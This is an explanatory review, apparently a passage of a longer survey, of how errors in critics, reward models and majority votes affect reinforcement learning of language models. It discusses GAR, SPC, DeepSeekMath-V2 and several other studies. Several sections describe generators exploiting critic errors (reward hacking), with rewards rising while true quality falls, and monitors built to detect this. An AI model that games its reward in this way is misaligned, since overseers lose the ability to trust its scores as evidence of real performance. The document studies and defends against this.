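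J is negative for each of these problems, so the theory of random errors predicts a collapse. The damage was milder, probably because every problem had a different wrong answer. The generator could become more likely to repeat mistakes it already made, but it couldn't learn a general rule for producing wrong answers. The theory also doesn't explain why random whole numbers as answer keys did more harm, pushing accuracy well below the original model's, even though almost no answer earns a reward under such keys.

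Ordinary human mistakes in training data also make models less accurate. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

### Errors that do no harm, or help

Some wrong rewards have little effect, and a few can speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why with a simplified generator that chooses among a fixed list of answers. In the simplest version, training raises or lowers the score behind each answer's probability at a speed equal to

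probability of the answer × advantage of the answer

In this example, the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a perfect answer earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and the rest earn −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the perfect answer and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, over 17 times as strong. The generator settles on the mediocre answer and may take a very long time to leave it. If a critic mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the perfect answer is above average, and training moves straight towards it.

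A critic can help in this way only when some answers are of intermediate quality. In most of the experiments above, answers were simply right or wrong, so there were no mediocre ones to reject. The effect matters more when answers can earn partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. Partial credit worked better in other cases, so the result doesn't settle which design to use.

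They also prove that a wrong reward for a very improbable answer makes almost no difference over a given length of training. This is consistent with the phrase that grew from 1% to 99%, because the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be for the guarantee to hold. A feature that grows slowly at first can look harmless for a long time.

Even with this theory, it is hard to predict which critic will train a good generator. Shang and colleagues adjusted a standard accuracy score to ignore errors likely to be harmless. The adjusted score usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

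### Warning signs in training curves

The critic's reward doesn't reliably show whether the generator is improving, because it also rises when the generator exploits an error. In the rubric experiments, the weak critic's reward was still at or near its peak when training ended, long after true quality had peaked. An unusually fast rise is a reason for suspicion. Rewards surged just before the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw, and Zhu and Kang's generator received higher rewards from wrong keys than from right ones.

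The most direct sign that training is amplifying a critic's errors is a growing gap between the critic's reward and a more trustworthy one. Huang and colleagues measured this gap by having GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. If the critic's reward approaches its maximum while the trusted reward stays flat, the generator has probably reached a plateau. If the trusted reward falls, a collapse has begun.

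A developer can also compare early answers with late ones to find phrases and formats that become more common among high-scoring answers, since a single answer may look normal. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that makes such comparisons from the training logs. It found the start of exploitation in all six runs tested, with an average error of 20 training steps, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

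When a trusted judge is too expensive, the generator's own probabilities may help developers decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the generator learns to write as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. With the weak critic, it then stopped shrinking or grew again, so the developers could have used it to decide when to stop.

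Shorter answers and less varied wording are weaker signs that training is going wrong. Both appeared when Zhu and Kang trained with wrong answer keys, but Gupta and Joshi advise against using variety to measure whether training is healthy. The share of problems solved within several attempts is more informative, because it can fall while accuracy on a single attempt still looks fine.

The early part of a training curve can make a run look better or worse than it will turn out. A run that is only delayed may look the same for many steps as one that is about to level off. When "python" earned approval 80% of the time, Qwen's true reward first fell as if training were collapsing, then began to recover after about step 100.

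## Training the critic and the generator together

A critic that never changes becomes less reliable as its generator improves, even if the generator isn't exploiting any particular phrase. Training removes the mistakes the critic catches and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose the hypothetical whole-solution critic judges a generator's solutions, half of which are right. As in the earlier example, a quarter of the wrong solutions are persuasive, and the critic approves 80% of those but only 13% of the clumsy ones. In each round, developers train the generator to reproduce the solutions the critic approved.

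| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong but persuasive | Wrong and clumsy | Wrong solutions approved (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 58% |
| 2 | 79% | 20% | 2% | 75% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 0.3% | 79% |

The generator stops improving at 80% accuracy. By then J has fallen from 0.50 to almost zero, although the critic still judges each kind of solution as it did before. If the critic approved 90% of persuasive wrong solutions, they would keep spreading and be as common as right ones after about 12 rounds.

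Gupta and Joshi cite a PRM that lost accuracy in this way as training went on. The obvious remedy is to keep training the critic on the generator's latest work. That work is unlabelled, so the critic needs some other signal of which steps are sound. Every signal developers have tried leaves some errors uncorrected.

### How GAR rewards its critic

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, trained a 7-billion-parameter generator alongside a 1.5-billion-parameter critic from the same model family. Their method, GAR, splits each solution at line breaks and similar markers, then merges neighbouring pieces into slices. A slice ends when a new line of thought begins or when it reaches about 320 tokens (word fragments). The critic briefly analyses each slice, gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is sound, and explains why.

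The generator earns 1 for a right final answer, plus the fraction of its slices that the critic approves. A right answer with 18 of 20 slices approved earns 1.9, and a wrong answer with every slice approved earns 1.

Before joint training, the team tuned the critic on slices that OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled. During joint training, the critic earns two rewards of its own. The alignment reward is the share of its verdicts that match the final answer, meaning yes for slices of a right solution and no for slices of a wrong one. The discriminative reward comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one model learns to tell real examples from another model's imitations. Here the critic reads equal numbers of slices from the generator and from reference solutions by DeepSeek-R1. It is trained to increase the average of

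log(score of a reference slice) + log(1 − score of a generated slice)

where the score is the critic's estimate of the probability that the slice came from a reference solution.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Final answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
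| With an untuned, fixed critic | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| With a tuned, fixed critic | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Critic updated with the alignment reward only | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Critic updated with the discriminative reward only | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Critic updated with both rewards | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Ordinary training on final answers accounts for 2.3 of the 7.3 points gained on AIME 2024. Adding a tuned critic accounts for another 2.3, and updating that critic accounts for the remaining 2.7. Each figure is an average of 30 runs, which reduces the effect of chance, but the test has only 30 problems, so 2.7 points is less than one problem. The similar pattern on AIME 2025 makes the result more convincing.

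The gain also depends on slice length. Accuracy was about 61% with slices of 320 to 800 tokens, but 56.5% with slices of 1,120 tokens, hardly better than with no critic. Liu and colleagues explain that very long slices usually contain at least one flaw, so the critic rejects most of them and its verdicts carry little information.

These results show that updating the critic helped the generator, but not that the critic's verdicts became more accurate. The paper gives no error rates for the critic on steps with known labels. In one example, the generator guesses a pattern in a sequence, lists values that contradict it and drops the guess. The critic rejects the slice because the reasoning "quickly contradicts itself", although abandoning a guess that fails a test is sound reasoning.

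### When the final answer grades every step

The alignment reward is based on the assumption that right answers come from sound steps and wrong answers from flawed ones. The table shows how this assumption affects the critic's reward for three solutions of ten slices each.

| Solution | Reward for accurate verdicts | Verdicts that earn the full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every slice sound | 1.0 | Approve everything |
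| Right answer, one flawed slice | 0.9 | Approve everything |
| Wrong answer after a slip in slice 9, which slice 10 relies on | 0.2 | Reject everything |

In the last solution, a critic that correctly approves the first eight slices loses most of its reward. An early slice doesn't show how the solution will end, so the critic learns to predict the ending. If q is the chance that the answer will be right, approving a slice earns q on average and rejecting it earns 1 − q. The critic therefore gets the most reward by approving a slice whenever q is above one half, whether or not the slice is sound.

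The alignment reward is in effect a rollout label based on a single completion, so it has the same faults as other rollout labels. In the earlier example, three of eight completions from step 2 of the cosine solution reached 152. The subtraction in that step is correct, but approving it would earn an average reward of 0.375, while rejecting it would earn 0.625. If the generator repairs 60% of its own errors, approving a flawed slice would earn 0.6 on average.

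GRPO cancels some of the critic's errors. If the critic rejects the opening of every answer to a hard problem, every reward in the group falls by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the drop. The harm comes from verdicts that fail to separate better answers from worse ones. A mistake that the generator usually repairs can get as much credit as correct work, so training does little to discourage it.

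The discriminative reward doesn't depend on the final answer, but it doesn't measure soundness either. The score that maximises it for a given kind of slice is

frequency in reference work / (frequency in reference work + frequency in generated work)

If a phrase appears in 2% of reference slices and 10% of generated ones, the optimal score for a slice containing it is 2/12, or 0.17, even if the reasoning is perfect. This reward can still help while the reference solutions are better than the generator's. As the two sets of solutions become alike, every score approaches one half and the training signal disappears.

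Liu and colleagues also used this reward deliberately to transfer a style. They trained a critic to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, then used it to train a generator. Human experts could distinguish the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% of the time after it, which is close to guessing.

### Rewarding only the last verdict

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a step, comment on it, mark it right or wrong, and continue. The model receives a critique reward only if its verdict on the final answer is correct. Early steps are not graded by the final answer, so the model loses no critique reward for approving sound steps before a late error, provided that it rejects the final answer.

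| Work judged | Critique reward | False rejections (a) | False approvals (b) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | No | 6.1% | 68.4% | 0.26 |
| Steps | Yes | 14.9% | 42.7% | 0.42 |
| Final answers | No | 4.3% | 78.8% | 0.17 |
| Final answers | Yes | 10.2% | 57.4% | 0.32 |

The reward made the critic much less lenient, but the critic still approved more than half of the wrong answers. The reward also more than doubled the critic's false rejection rate on steps. One reason may be that GRPO applies the reward to every comment in a solution. If the critic approves the false formula in step 3 of the cosine solution but rejects the final answer of 28, training reinforces both verdicts.

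The error rates for steps are based on labels from GPT-5-mini. When Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel the AIME 2024 steps, it marked 10.1% of them as flawed, compared with 19.2% for GPT-5-mini. The trained model rejected about 61 of the roughly 250 steps in an average solution to these problems. About 32 of those rejections were false by GPT-5-mini's labels, and about 45 by Claude's. A generator that revised every rejected step would mostly be revising sound ones.

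The model solved 48.4% of problems with its comments switched on and 48.5% with them off, so the comments didn't help it while it was solving problems. Using its step verdicts as an extra training reward raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered success within eight attempts by 0.5 points. The team did not consider this a robust gain.

### Planted errors

When a model deliberately puts an error into a correct step, the altered step can be labelled as wrong without further checking. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. The first copy rewrites correct steps to contain subtle errors, and the second acts as the critic, judging a mixture of correct and altered steps. The critic receives a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The first copy receives +1 only if its error harms the solution and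 the critic misses it.

To confirm that an altered step is flawed, a solver completes the solution several times from the original step and from the altered one. The pair enters the training data only if at least 75% of completions from the original succeed and none from the altered step do.

This rule makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many useful examples. If the solver recovers from an error 20% of the time, all eight completions would fail only 17% of the time, so the rule would usually discard the pair. It also discards correct steps in problems that are hard for the solver. The critic therefore trains mostly on fatal errors in fairly easy problems. The errors also come from only five predefined types and, like those in PRMBench, may not resemble accidental mistakes.

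The critic's accuracy on a balanced set of sound and flawed ProcessBench steps rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of play and to 77.7% after two. The table shows its error rates on two other tests, including DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models.

| Rounds of play | PRM800K: a | PRM800K: b | DeltaBench: a | DeltaBench: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.2% | 25.8% | 54.1% | 36.0% |
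| 1 | 40.6% | 13.9% | 31.6% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 23.1% | 31.8% | 47.2% |

After the first round, the critic became stricter on PRM800K and more lenient on DeltaBench. J rose on both tests in each round, reaching 0.52 on PRM800K and 0.21 on DeltaBench. Even so, at a false rejection rate of 25%, the critic would object to at least one step in 94% of correct ten-step solutions if its errors were independent.

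The critic stops learning if it catches the generator's errors too easily. After the first round, newly planted errors fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and a second round between the critic and the generator lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Using the same errors against the original critic, which they fooled 32.5% of the time, raised accuracy to 77.7%.

Both models were first trained on PRM800K's human labels, so Chen and colleagues' claim that their method needs no manual step labels is true only of the rounds of play.

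### Criticism that a particular generator can use

The CTRL critic learned from whether revised programs passed their tests, and it gave better advice without giving much better verdicts. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, apply a similar idea to writing and research reports, which have no such tests. They first found that a judge rated larger critics' comments more highly, but that following those comments didn't help a given generator improve more. Larger generators improved more from the same comments.

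The critic's reward comes from a judge, gpt-oss-120B, which is given the task, the first draft, the comments and the revision. It assesses whether the comments identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on them, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. The generator is then trained to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts, and training alternates between the two models for three rounds.

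On WritingBench, the generator's score rose from 72.3 to 76.0 with a critic trained once and to 76.7 with one updated each round. A much larger critic with no special training raised it to 75.4, so updating the critic added only a small part of the total gain. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, though, human readers preferred the generator trained with the updated critic 36 times and the one trained with the fixed critic 5 times.

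The critic also helped more when it was trained for the generator it was critiquing. A critic trained for this generator raised its score by 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 and 2.3 for critics trained for two smaller models. Immediate revisions improved by 2.8 points with the right comments but by only 0.6 with comments meant for a different draft, so the gain didn't come just from having another try.

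This reward can't correct the judge's own mistakes. If the critic requests a needless change, the generator makes it and the judge scores the result highly, the critic learns to make the same request again. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and its top choice matched the original judge's for 89.5% of prompts. This makes it less likely that the choices reflect a quirk of one judge, but it doesn't rule out a preference that both judges share.

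In software, tests can replace the judge. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained one model to write web pages, criticise them and revise them. A browser tests every page, but the critic sees only the requirements and the source code. For each critique, the team calculates

share of met requirements approved + share of unmet requirements rejected − 1

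This reward is the Youden index for a single page, and it is noisy because a page has only five or six explicit requirements on average. If only two of them are unmet, the verdict on either one changes the reward by 0.5.

After 15 training updates, the team added a reward for the average improvement across three revisions that used the critique. The table compares this schedule with simpler ones.

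| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Better revisions only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Accurate verdicts, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

The order in which the team introduced the rewards seems to matter, perhaps because early revisions are too unreliable to show which critiques are good. The critic helped more on some tests than on others. A model trained to revise without critiques scored 40.0 on WebRise, close to the best result, but only 26.7 on WebGen-Bench.

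### Checking whether the objections are real

A critic can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. In one of GAR's examples, the generator claims that every positive multiple of 4 is a difference of two positive squares. The critic rightly rejects this, since 4 is not. But it also says that the claim fails for numbers that are four times the square of a prime. That is false, because 36 is four times 3² and equals 10² − 8². GAR uses only the verdict, so the mistake is harmless there, but it could mislead a generator that used the critic's comments to revise its work.

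The model that checks the critic's comments in DeepSeekMath-V2 is meant to catch such mistakes. Shao and colleagues had experts grade the comments, then trained the checking model on the grades. The critic's reward became

format × (1 − |its score − the expert's score|) × quality of its comments

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the critic correctly gives the cosine solution 0, but only because of an imaginary error in step 2. If the checking model recognises that the error is imaginary, the last factor is 0 and so is the reward.

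The average quality of the comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the same checking model was used to supply the reward and to measure the improvement, so part of the rise could reflect comments that this model tends to score highly.

Checking objections reduces false rejections but can't reveal an error the critic missed. This matters because DeepSeek also used the two models to label new proofs. The critic reads each proof several times, and the checking model votes on whether its objections are real. A proof gets the lowest score enough confirmed critiques support, and counts as correct if no reading produces a confirmed objection. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its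 labels agreed well with expert judgement.

Having the critic read a proof several times helps catch flaws that it detects only some of the time. If each reading independently has an 80% chance of missing a persuasive flaw, eight readings will all miss it about 17% of the time. But if the proof relies on a false claim about cosines that the generator and critic both accept, extra readings won't help, and the proof will enter the training data as correct.

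### When verdicts become training data

DeepSeekMath-V2 also shows how one mistake could reach both models. In every round, the generator starts as a copy of the newly trained critic. From the second round on, the critic starts from a model that combines the skills of writing and checking proofs through rejection fine-tuning, which means training on a model's own outputs after discarding those that fail a check. If a proof with a false formula passes the check, the next model can learn to write the formula and to accept it.

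A critic trained on its own verdicts becomes more confident in its mistakes. Suppose developers label each solution by a majority of nine verdicts from the critic in the opening example. Like the panel of nine critics described earlier, the majority would approve almost all the persuasive wrong solutions and reject almost all the clumsy ones. A new critic that learned these labels perfectly would appear to have improved, because its false approval rate on the original mix of solutions would be 25% instead of 30%. But it would approve almost all the persuasive wrong solutions, and another round of labelling would mark them as correct again.

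Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 1.2% of the training examples exploited a faulty reward, yet two of six models later learned to do the same and lost accuracy.

### Majority votes that drift from the truth

Some developers use no separate critic and instead compute the reward from the generator's own answers. The most common method treats the generator's most frequent answer as correct. Suppose that two of eight answers to the cosine problem are 28, which is wrong, one is 152, which is correct, and the other five are wrong and all different. The two answers of 28 earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and five of the eight rewards are correct. Training makes 28 more common. Once all eight answers are 28, the average reward is 1 and every reward is wrong. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, so this problem no longer provides a training signal to change the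 answer.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because most wrong answers didn't match the majority. If the generator had then settled on each problem's original majority answer, reward accuracy would have fallen to 37% while the average reward rose to 1. Settling this way could still improve a weak generator. In the same study, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

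He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that every reward of this kind strengthens what the model already prefers. Accuracy rises and then falls, and the timing depends more on the model's initial ability than on the training settings. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the study's majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from roughly 80% to 48% over some 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. Even the most stable runs collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps.

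Treating each problem separately doesn't fully explain a collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that problems share the same network parameters, so learning a wrong answer to one can change the answers to others. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every problem. Training on small sets of problems is safer, and He and colleagues saw no collapse on such sets even when the initial majority answer to every problem was wrong.

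Updating the judge along with the generator delays reward exploitation but may not prevent it. One reward that a generator can produce itself is its confidence in its choice of words. Gupta and Joshi report that a generator began exploiting a frozen copy of this measure near step 100, but did not exploit a continuously updated version during the 150 steps tested. In longer runs elsewhere, the updated version also collapsed. He and colleagues had more success when a model checked its own work on tasks where checking is easier than solving, but they call this evidence preliminary.

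Average accuracy can fail to show that training has made a model unable to solve problems it once could. In results pooled over three models, majority-vote training made the models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gain it for only 0.7%, although single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

A little outside checking can restore most of the lost performance. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that requires a Lean proof of the majority answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with known answers. In another study, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the developers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

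Even an unreliable checker can help if its verdicts only change how much each answer counts in a vote. In one study, 25% to 39% of a tool-based checker's approvals were correct, but giving approved answers more weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding the answers that the checker rejected made results worse, probably because false rejections removed correct answers from the vote.
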